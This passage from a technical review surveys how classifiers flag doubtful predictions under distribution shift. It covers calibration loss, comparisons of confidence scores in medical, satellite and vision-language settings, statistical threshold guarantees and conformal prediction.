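In the middle row, the score separates right from wrong predictions as well as before, but the selective risk rises sevenfold because wrong predictions are five times as common. In the bottom row, the threshold accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, so rejecting 400 inputs does not lower the error rate.

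A loss of calibration is easier to repair if the order of the scores has not changed. If the new data only inflate the scores, an operator with some labelled new data can raise the threshold and get the old trade-off back. Without labels, the operator will probably keep the old threshold and accept too many errors, and any guarantee attached to that threshold no longer holds.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) measured accuracy and ranking separately. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and the Dice score measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one (1 is perfect). Mild noise and blur lowered the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517 and the AUROC for errors from 0.765 to 0.648. Strong noise, blur and a lower resolution lowered the Dice score to 0.186, but the AUROC was 0.655, no worse than under the mild shift. Refusing the doubtful pixels still helped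 little, because most pixels were wrong and the score was too weak to pick out the correct ones.

Researchers have known about the loss of calibration since at least 2019, when Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on corrupted data. Lehmann and colleagues report that, in those tests, temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift. They found the same in their own satellite experiments. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, so it contained no information about cloud, and then added simulated cloud at five grades of severity. At grade 3, the average ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

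Choosing the best-calibrated network in advance did not help either. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under grade 3 cloud. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and values near 0 mean unrelated ones.

### Scores from four fields on one task

Several research fields developed scores for flagging doubtful predictions, and each field tested them in its own way. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that most of these tests used either unchanged data or classes absent from the training data. Few covered the many cases in between, such as a known disease photographed with an unfamiliar camera.

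They therefore gave scores from all the fields the same task, which was to rank a classifier's predictions so that a threshold could remove the wrong ones. Their benchmark, which Traub and colleagues later reused, has six image datasets. The shifts include 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths, unseen varieties of known classes, a new hospital, new camera locations and entirely new classes. The table gives some AURCs for small convolutional networks:

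| Test data | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout runs | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 0.0056 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Tissue images, familiar hospitals | 0.0101 | 0.0069 | 0.0050 | 0.0041 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.132 | 0.218 |
| Wildlife photographs, familiar locations | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.143 | 0.101 |
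| Wildlife photographs, new locations | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.144 | 0.089 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the MSP across a realistic range of shifts. The plain MSP or its dropout version was the best score, or close to it, on nearly all the data except new classes. The tissue images are a partial exception, since ConfidNet did better on them at both the familiar hospitals and the new one. Results on these images varied so much between training runs that the researchers used ten runs instead of the usual five.

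The Deep Gamblers reserve had the lowest AURC of the four scores at the familiar hospitals, but at the new one its AURC was about 50% higher than the MSP's, so a result on familiar data can be a poor guide to a new setting. Part of this difference may come from the classifier rather than the score, because Deep Gamblers trains the network with a different loss and AURC depends on both the classifier and the score. The earlier objection to AURC, that a few very confident errors can determine the result, also applies here.

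The benchmark also revealed a rounding problem in the usual MSP. Computers normally store softmax outputs with 32 bits, which rounds an output very close to 1 to exactly 1. Predictions rounded this way tie, so no threshold can separate them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the predictions, and the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859. With 64 bits, it was 0.949. A researcher who compares a new score with a 32-bit MSP may therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the ties. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax also reduces the problem.

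### Why detecting unknown classes is a different task

Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers justify out-of-distribution detection by the need to catch a classifier's errors but never test whether their methods catch them.

Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors on 1,000 familiar images and 200 errors on 1,000 images from a new camera. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images gives the familiar images high scores and the new-camera images low scores. If the system rejects the low-scoring images, it discards 800 correct answers and still accepts 50 wrong ones. The detector's AUROC is 1 for unfamiliar images but only about 0.67 for errors.

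If the new images belong to unknown classes, the two tasks nearly coincide, because every answer on those images is wrong. This is where methods such as the Mahalanobis distance do best. The next table gives AURCs for the vision transformer:

| Test data | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.0098 | 0.0160 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
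| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| House numbers, with digits left out of training | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.053 | 0.049 |

(For the last two rows, Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's errors on known classes from the test, so those figures measure only how well a score refuses the new classes.)

A distance does poorly in the first four rows for at least two reasons. It can miss ambiguous inputs, such as the earlier blurred garment. A new camera can also move every image away from the training data by a similar amount, so the distance mostly reflects the change of camera, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

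Medical studies have found the same mismatch. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that networks outlined organs and tumours well on some shifted scans, and failed on several scans from the same source as the training data. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), which tested scores on images without a shift, found that methods known for better outlier detection or calibration did not necessarily find more errors, and that none consistently beat the MSP.

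### When refusing the least confident gains nothing

Lehmann and colleagues also tested refusals on four sets of satellite and aerial images. For each of their 16 encoders, they measured how much accuracy rose when the system refused the 10% of images with the lowest MSP. As the simulated corruption became more severe, this gain fell towards zero. It became slightly negative under cloud for one simple baseline, and under sensor noise for three encoders pretrained on satellite images.

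Refusing the least confident predictions lowers accuracy whenever those predictions are right more often than the rest. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 cloudy images and gets 150 right. In 900 of them, thick cloud hides the ground, and the classifier labels them "snow" with high confidence. The other 100 have thinner cloud. The classifier detects fragments of fields and houses in these, has low confidence in any one class, and gets 30 right. Refusing those 100 images leaves 120 right answers out of 900, so accuracy falls from 15% to 13.3%.

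The measured gain had very little room to rise, however. If accuracy is a and every refused prediction is wrong, refusing 10% raises accuracy only from a to a/0.9. The table below works out this limit from the mean accuracies, and sets the mean E-AURC beside the value that a random score would have at the same accuracy:

| Condition | Mean accuracy | Largest possible gain | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random score |
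|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.84 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

At grade 5, even a perfect score would have gained only 1.7 percentage points, so a gain near zero is weak evidence about the ranking. The E-AURC, which is more informative, rose from about 26% of the value expected from a random ranking on clean images to 51% at grade 3 and 71% at grade 5. These shares are rough, and probably too low, because they use accuracies averaged over encoders and datasets. The MSP therefore became much worse at finding errors, but on average it was still better than chance.

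Lehmann and colleagues conclude that refusals cannot prevent confident errors. In their feature analysis, which covers all three kinds of corruption, 9.9% of the test images had unusually large feature changes and were misclassified with confidence above 0.9. The share was about 14% for the specialized encoders and 6% for the general ones. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept all of these errors.

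They also tried to correct the confidence itself. Ensembles of five final layers reduced the ECE somewhat at grade 3 but increased it for one encoder at grade 5. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose output includes its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing refusals on changes in the network's features instead, for example with the Mahalanobis distance. This can make sense despite that distance's poor results above, because its usefulness depends on how severe the shift is. If only 15% of the answers are right, the operator should refuse the whole batch, and a detector of unfamiliar images is good enough for that. Under grade 3 motion blur, however, accuracy was still 66%. Refusing every blurred image would discard about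 two right answers for each wrong one, so the operator needs a score that separates wrong answers from right ones.

### The case for logit margins

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes replacing the MSP with the margin, the difference between the two largest logits. The goal is a single score that catches errors on familiar data, errors on changed data and inputs from unknown classes. A version that first divides each logit by the norm of its class's weight vector performed about equally well.

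Their main argument is that the scale of the logits can affect the order of predictions by MSP, but never by margin. They illustrate this with four clusters of points in a plane, centred at (±0.71, ±0.71) and each with a variance of 0.15 in both directions. The logit for a class is the point's coordinates multiplied by those of the class centre and summed. Here are two points that belong most probably to the cluster in the upper right:

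| Point | Margin | MSP | True probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.89 |
| (2, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The margin ranks the two points correctly, but the MSP reverses them. The point (2, 0.1) is almost on the boundary with the cluster in the lower right, but two of the four classes are practically ruled out, which raises its MSP. The point (0.3, 0.3) is nearer the middle, where the logits are small and the softmax output is more even.

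The example is weaker evidence against the MSP than it looks, because dividing the logits by 0.15 makes softmax give exactly the true class probabilities, and by Chow's rule the MSP is then the best possible score. Temperature scaling would find this value given enough labelled data. Liang and colleagues reply in effect that real networks have no natural scale to choose, and that calibration methods remain unreliable. A shift in the data can also make the old temperature wrong, which is a reasonable argument for a score that does not need one.

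They tested the scores on EVA, an image classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and on two datasets with natural shifts. One has wildlife photographs from familiar and new locations. The other has Amazon reviews by familiar and new customers, which a text classifier sorts by sentiment. The table gives the average selective risk over the lowest coverages, up to 10%, and over all coverages:

| Test data | Margin, up to 10% | MSP, up to 10% | Margin, all | MSP, all |
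|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet with corrupted copies | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet with unknown classes | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| Wildlife, familiar and new locations | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Reviews, familiar and new customers | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.142 | 0.140 |

When the ImageNet test data included unknown classes, an average of 13% of the predictions that MSP ranked most confident were wrong, compared with 1% for margin. This difference matters most to a cautious operator, who accepts only the most confident predictions. But MSP was already far worse on unchanged ImageNet images, so the unknown classes did not cause the difference. The scale of this network's logits may have caused it. Rounding could have a similar effect, because it gives the most confident predictions the same score.

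On the natural shifts, the margin did only about as well as the MSP. The two were also comparable on an ImageNet network that Liang and colleagues trained with SelectiveNet's method, and Kalita and Singh found almost identical AUROCs for them on convolutional networks. The margin therefore seems to help more with a badly scaled MSP than with shift itself. A developer can compare the two on labelled data with almost no extra computation, since both use the same logits.

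The energy score did very badly on the wildlife photographs. With the new locations included, its selective risk averaged 0.34 over all coverages and was slightly higher at the lowest coverages. Using the energy score to decide which photographs to refuse therefore did not make the remaining answers more reliable.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can fail when a shift is severe. When they moved the points in their four clusters by large random amounts, the margin lost its advantage at high coverage. They consider this case less worrying because nobody would deploy a classifier that works so badly. The cloud experiment suggests a weakness in that argument, since a classifier can work well when it is deployed and badly afterwards. Liang and colleagues also leave open how to choose the threshold. Even if the margin ranks the new data well, an operator without labels will find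 it hard to tell which margin is large enough.

### New hospitals and artificial damage

Medical images allow a direct comparison between artificial corruption and the changes that occur in practice. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, cell microscopy and lung scans. They simulated corruption with changes in brightness, motion blur, distortion and noise. For the natural shifts, they held back certain clinics, laboratory batches or types of lesion during training. The table shows AURCs for four of the scores, including one by DeVries and Taylor, who train a network to output its own confidence:

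| Task and change | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout runs | Deep Gamblers reserve | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, none | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.147 |
| X-rays, corruption | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.265 | 0.184 |
| X-rays, another collection | 0.231 | 0.221 | 0.328 | 0.235 |
| Microscopy, none | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.129 |
| Microscopy, corruption | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.550 | 0.623 |
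| Microscopy, new batches | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.381 | 0.514 |
| Skin, none | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Skin, corruption | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Skin, new clinics | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Skin, new lesion types | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.455 |

No score wins everywhere. Averaging the MSP over dropout runs gave the best results overall, but its advantage over the plain MSP was small. (The two have identical figures for skin lesions, which suggests that dropout had no effect on that network.)

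The effects of artificial corruption were a poor predictor of the effects of natural shifts. Corruption did more damage than new batches did in microscopy, but less than a new collection did for X-rays. On the skin images, neither the results under corruption nor those from new clinics predicted what happened with new lesion types. The score by DeVries and Taylor was about 12% worse than the MSP on corrupted microscopy images and 59% worse on new batches.

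Even two shifts of the same kind can favour different scores. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best on new skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on those from a hospital in Barcelona. On the X-rays, dropout helped when the corruption made images brighter and hurt when it made them darker. A developer who tests the scores at one new hospital therefore can't assume that the best one there will be the best at the next.

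Bungert and colleagues examined individual errors to find out why the scores failed. Some malignant lesions from the New York centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, so they looked benign. Among the new lesion types, benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes that had marked malignant ones in training. Features that had been reliable in training now supported the wrong answer. When this happens, a score computed from the same features tends to rise along with the error.

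More recent medical studies report similar problems. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested ensembles on tissue images under a natural shift. Accuracy on the remaining images fell as one of the ensembles, CreDE, rejected more. The paper's own method, CreDRO, did best in the same test, so the failure depended on the score as well as the data.

A system can also reject most of its inputs when the data change. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on one ultrasound dataset and applied them to another without changing any thresholds. They had set the main threshold so that half of the images from the first dataset would pass a check on how much the networks disagreed. On the second dataset, the system sent 83.7% of the images to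 a radiologist, and the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

It is hard to tell which change caused this. The share of malignant images was 72% in the training dataset and 38% in the new one, and the two datasets also marked the nodules differently. Natural shifts often combine several changes, unlike artificial corruptions, which change one thing at a time. On the familiar images, the disagreement check predicted errors less well than the MSP, with an AURC of 0.045 against 0.031.

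Results on ordinary photographs are similar. CANARY's many wins were mostly on artificially corrupted images, and a different score beat it on drawings and sculptures. Artificial corruptions are still useful for showing how a ranking gets worse as damage increases, as in the CIFAR-10 results in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, but their strength is arbitrary. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and period, in which models lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance. In their own study, the encoders lost about 60% of their accuracy under grade 3 cloud.

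### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without training on the specific classes. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a short text about each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The model compares the image with every text and picks the class whose text matches best. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, so a developer can compute the MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy in the usual way, as *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) describes.

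The same formulas can be applied to CLIP, but at least one weakness remains. *ViLU* (2025) measured how well several scores find CLIP's errors on 13 image datasets. Maximum concept matching, a score closely related to the MSP, did well where CLIP was accurate and badly where it wasn't. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP was right only 35.8% of the time. The score's AUROC for errors there was 0.641, compared with 0.743 for BayesVLM, a method designed for vision-language models. Without labels, an operator doesn't know the model's accuracy on a new task, and so doesn't know whether the score is reliable there.

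CLIP learned from a broad collection of images and texts and never trained on the task, so this is not quite a shift from training data to test data, but it does show that wide pretraining hasn't removed the problem. *ViLU* trains a separate network to predict the errors, which requires labelled examples. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, instead adjust the class descriptions using a few examples, and claim that the benefit extends to shifted data.

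The Amazon reviews are the most direct evidence here for text. When the reviews came from new customers, the average selective risk of the MSP rose only from 0.123 to 0.140, and the margin, entropy and MSP performed about equally well. This was a mild test, because the reviews came from the same shop and the classifier was trained for the task. The earlier experiments with Gemma 3, a general language model answering multiple-choice questions, didn't involve a shift between training and test data.

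Some models that answer in words do not provide a score. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) studied systems that return only a verdict on an X-ray. That verdict can change with the wording of the question and with the program that reads the reply. A threshold needs a number for each prediction, so none of the scores above applies directly to such a system. If a model exposes the logits of its words, simple scores may still be competitive. The same paper cites a test in which a medical model was moved from one collection of chest X-rays to another, and the uncertainty of a single model was a better guide than an ensemble.

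## Can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

An operator who wants at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong can use labelled data to choose a threshold. These data must be separate from the training set, because a network is usually more confident and more often right on examples it trained on. The obvious method is to try many thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most inputs while the observed error rate stays within 5%. A statistical bound can turn this into a guarantee, but only for new data from the same source as the labelled data.

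### Why the observed error rate is not enough

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested the obvious method on artificial scores. In each trial, they chose a threshold on 200 labelled cases and measured the selective risk on 5,000 new ones from the same source. They compared it with a method that requires an upper bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate, to meet the target. The table shows the average coverage and how often the selective risk exceeded the target:

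| Error rate without refusals | Target | Coverage, observed rate | Target exceeded | Coverage, upper bound | Target exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 49% of trials | 1% | never |
| 10% | 10% | 98% | 9% | 55% | never |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 73% | 0% | never |
| 30% | 20% | 83% | 59% | 48% | never |

The obvious method targets an error rate right at the limit, so chance alone would push the actual rate over the limit in about half the trials. It can exceed the limit more often than that because it tends to select thresholds that happened to look good on the 200 cases. Zhou and Wang counted every excess, however small, so these figures don't show how far the error rates were above the limit.

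In the third row, the operator had to choose between a threshold that missed its target in 73% of trials and a system that refused everything. The operator had too few labelled cases to support a 5% guarantee with a score of that quality.

### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

Suppose the system accepts m labelled cases at some fixed threshold and gets x of them wrong. The binomial upper bound b is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would have only a small probability δ. It solves

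Σ (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to x

If there are no errors, only the first term remains. The equation becomes (1 − b)^m = δ, which gives b = 1 − δ^(1/m). With δ = 0.05, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the bounds are:

| Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
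| 500 | 5 | 1% | 2.1% |

If a classifier makes no errors on m accepted cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate for accepted cases is roughly 3/m. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% at that confidence level, an operator needs 299 accepted cases without an error. A guarantee of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The 95% refers to the random draw of labelled cases. If many operators each drew their own set, at most 5% would get a bound below the true error rate. An operator can't tell from their set alone whether their bound is too low.

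Cruder bounds need more data to guarantee the same error rate. Hoeffding's inequality is a common choice because its formula is simple. But in Zhou and Wang's set-up, it needs 380 accepted cases without an error to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, while the binomial bound needs 73. With only 200 cases, Hoeffding's inequality could not guarantee that rate even for a perfect classifier.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

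Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If an operator tried 20 thresholds and the bounds failed independently, the chance of at least one failing would be up to 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept many of the same cases, so their failures overlap and the actual chance is lower. But an operator who picks the threshold with the highest coverage is especially likely to pick one whose bound is too low.

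The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. The chance that any of the bounds fails is then at most δ, so the operator can choose freely among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the bound on the error rate for 500 cases without an error rises from 0.6% to 1.2%.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a way to test several thresholds without dividing the allowed failure probability, δ, among them. The operator tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first one whose error bound exceeds the target. The operator can end up with a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For a 5% target at 95%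 confidence, the starting threshold must accept at least 59 cases to have a chance of passing.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that defined the pair (f, g), finds the threshold with a binary search. It takes a trained classifier, a score, a target risk, a value of δ and m labelled examples, and works as follows:

1. Sort the examples by score.
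2. Set the threshold at the middle example, so that the system accepts about half of them.
3. Compute the binomial bound on the error rate of the accepted examples, with δ divided by the number of steps in the search.
4. If the bound is below the target, move the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, move it to accept fewer. Each move halves the remaining range.
5. Stop after log₂ m steps, rounded up, and return the threshold and its bound.

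With 25,000 examples, the search takes 15 steps, so the correction divides δ by only 15.

As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold failed. Returning the passing threshold with the greatest coverage is safer. The labels also influence which thresholds the search tries, and dividing δ by 15 ignores those it might have tried with other labels. This does no harm if the true selective risk never falls as coverage rises. Otherwise, a strict correction has to count every threshold the search could have reached, which is why Zhou and Wang divide δ by the full number of labelled cases.

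Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the algorithm to ImageNet with the MSP as the score. They used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and a similar number to test it, with 99.9% confidence. In the "top-5" rows, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five most probable classes:

| Network and measure | Target | Coverage | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top-5 | 2% | 59.35% | 1.89% |
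| VGG-16, top-5 | 2% | 53.51% | 1.79% |
| ResNet-50, single answer | 2% | 25.85% | 1.64% |
| ResNet-50, single answer | 5% | 48.78% | 4.74% |
| ResNet-50, single answer | 10% | 65.02% | 9.88% |

The first row shows the best-known result, but a system that must name one class could answer for only about a quarter of the images at the same target error rate. These networks are old, and a more accurate one would answer for more images. The test error rates are close to the targets because 25,000 images leave little uncertainty for the bound to cover.

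### A small case: ShiftGuard

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) uses far fewer labels. It compares five scores for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has an accuracy of 92.92%. It tests each score at up to 21 thresholds, using 250, 500 or 1,000 labelled images. This makes up to 315 combinations, so the correction divides δ = 0.05 by 315.

The entropy of the softmax output was one of the best scores. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% target, the chosen threshold accepted 846 images, of which the classifier got 15 wrong. The observed error rate was 1.8%, and the corrected upper bound was 4.03%, compared with about 2.7% without the correction. On the 10,000 test images, coverage was 84.82% and selective risk was 2.05%.

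The operator asked for an error rate of 5% and got about 2%, which meant refusing more images than necessary. Part of the gap comes from the correction for 315 combinations, and part from the coarse grid, which allowed coverage to change only in steps of about five percentage points.

The next table gives the test coverage for the 5% target:

| Score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
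| MSP | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance to the centre of the predicted class | none | none | 62.0% |
| MSP, entropy and distance combined | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

"None" means that no threshold passed, so the system refused everything. With the correction, a 5% guarantee requires 171 accepted images if there are no errors and 220 if there is one. With only 250 images, a score that ranks even one wrong answer near the top will probably have no passing threshold.

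The result for entropy with 250 images was probably partly luck. At about 70% coverage, entropy's error rate on the test images was 0.6%, so about two in three samples of roughly 177 accepted images would contain at least one error. A different set of 250 images might well have left the system unable to answer anything.

Gogulapati's certificate limits the error rate of accepted answers, unlike Kalita and Singh's, which only limits how often small changes flip an answer. Despite the method's name, Gogulapati tested it only on unshifted images and makes no claim about shifted ones. The results come from a single training run, so they can't show which of two similar scores is better.

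### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true class. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the simplest version, which works as follows for a guarantee of 90%:

1. For each of n labelled images that the network did not train on, compute one minus the softmax probability of the true class. The result is high when the network was badly wrong.
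2. Sort these n numbers and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new image, return every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 500 labelled images, q is the 451st smallest number. If q is 0.80, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. The earlier output of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for chicken and 0.09 for dog gives the set {cat, chicken}, while an output of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 gives {cat}.

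If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its number is equally likely to fall at any of the 501 positions in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 451, in which case the set contains the true class, is 451/501, or just over 90%. This holds however poor the network is, but a poor network produces sets so large that they are of little use.

(Papers on conformal prediction call this 90% "coverage". Here, coverage still means the share of inputs that a system answers.)

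### What the 90% covers

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that it can hold even if all the errors fall in one group of people. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, the prediction sets could miss the true class for every patient in that group and for nobody else.

An operator can get a guarantee for each group by running the procedure separately on each one, which requires labelled cases from every group. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanners in vehicles, notes that such guarantees become uninformative for groups with few cases.

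Conformal prediction can also serve as a reject option, with the system answering only when the set contains exactly one class. It is tempting to conclude that 90% of those answers are right, but this doesn't follow. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the correct error rate for two classes. An empty set is always wrong, and a set with both classes is always right. If ε is the overall error rate of the sets, then

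error rate of single-class sets = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single-class sets

Suppose ε is 0.10 and, out of 1,000 inputs, 600 get both classes and 400 get one. All 100 errors must then be among the 400 single-class answers, so 25% of those answers are wrong. The error rate among single-class answers can also be lower than 10%. If 80 inputs get empty sets and 900 get one class, the empty sets account for 80 of the 100 errors, so 20 of the 900 single-class answers are wrong, or about 2%.

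Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate. They also show that if an operator sets the cut-off once, using a limited number of labelled examples, the guarantee must also include the chance that those examples were misleading. When there are more than two classes to choose from, prediction sets of two or more classes can also miss the true class, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

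The paper treats an empty set as a sign of novelty and a set with both classes as a sign of ambiguity. How well this works depends on the score. If the network gives an umbrella a 0.99 probability of being a shirt, the procedure above returns {shirt} rather than an empty set.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) changes the procedure to produce more single-class sets while keeping the same average guarantee. In the two-class example without empty sets, increasing the share of single-class sets from 40% to 80% would halve the error rate among them, from 25% to 12.5%. The guarantee still applies only to the average over all sets.

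### Guarantees for the accepted cases

Several newer methods aim directly at the error rate of the accepted cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) sets the target that the probability of a wrong answer, given that the confidence exceeds the threshold, should be at most α. Standard conformal methods can't handle this target because they need a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, and a stricter threshold can raise the selective risk, as in the earlier example of the cloudy images. The paper instead derives its bound from how stable the chosen threshold is when the labelled data change slightly.

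*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) uses e-values. An e-value here is a non-negative number whose product with the unknown loss averages at most one, so a large e-value is evidence that the loss is small. The system accepts a prediction when its e-value is large enough. This also works for losses other than right or wrong, such as the size of an error in a predicted health risk.

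Other methods control more than one quantity. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) first decides which inputs to accept and then builds sets for them, with guarantees for both stages. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds the selective risk together with the share of accepted inputs. Bounding both prevents a system from meeting its error target by refusing almost everything. The paper does not claim robustness to distribution shift.

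### When the mix of cases changes

A guarantee can fail when the mix of cases changes, even if the classifier is as good as before on every kind of case. Suppose 90% of the accepted cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5%. The selective risk is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, which meets a target of 1%. If the accepted cases become half easy and half hard, with the same classifier and threshold, the selective risk nearly triples to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.75%.

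Zhou and Wang measured how often a guarantee fails when the test data come from groups that weren't in the labelled set. They created six artificial groups with different error rates and scores, and set thresholds using the binomial bound, which allows a threshold to miss its target in up to 10% of trials. When the labelled and test sets both contained all six groups, the thresholds missed their targets in at most 1% of trials. When they set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the other three, it missed in 11% to 30% of trials, depending on the target. The groups differed a great deal, so these rates don't predict how often the guarantee will fail elsewhere.

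They found the same pattern with a detector of AI-generated images. The threshold was meant to keep the share of fakes among accepted images below 20%, and in each trial the test images came from three generators absent from the labelled set. The outcome depended almost entirely on which generators these were. The threshold missed its target in none of the trials with at most one of the three hardest generators, in 21% of trials with two, and in every trial with all three. An average failure rate over many such trials would therefore be a poor guide to a particular deployment.

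As a precaution, an operator can set a separate threshold for each known group and use the strictest one. In the artificial test with a 10% target, this reduced the failure rate from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. It also provides no guarantee for a group the operator has never seen.

### Reweighting the labelled data

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, they can weight each labelled case by its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old data. In the example above, an easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a hard one gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error rate of the old accepted cases is 2.75%, which is the correct rate for the new mix, so the operator can see that the threshold needs to be stricter.

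Angelopoulos and Bates warn that uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. In this example, the 100 hard cases now carry half of the total weight, so 1,000 accepted cases have an effective sample size of only 360. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise finds that large weights may require more labelled data. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but usually biases it.

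Reweighting by the input is valid only under covariate shift, where an input of a given kind has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. If hard cases also become harder, the corrected figure is too low. The new data must also resemble some of the old, because reweighting old data that contain no umbrellas cannot make them represent umbrellas.

In practice, operators have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, which adds error. *KMM-CP* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to inputs for which the weights are reliable, and suggests that a hospital could pass the rest to clinicians. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee under shift but assumes that the weights are given. Before relying on Bai and Jin's claim that their method extends readily to shifted data, an operator should check what the method assumes about the shift.

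### Watching the refusal rate

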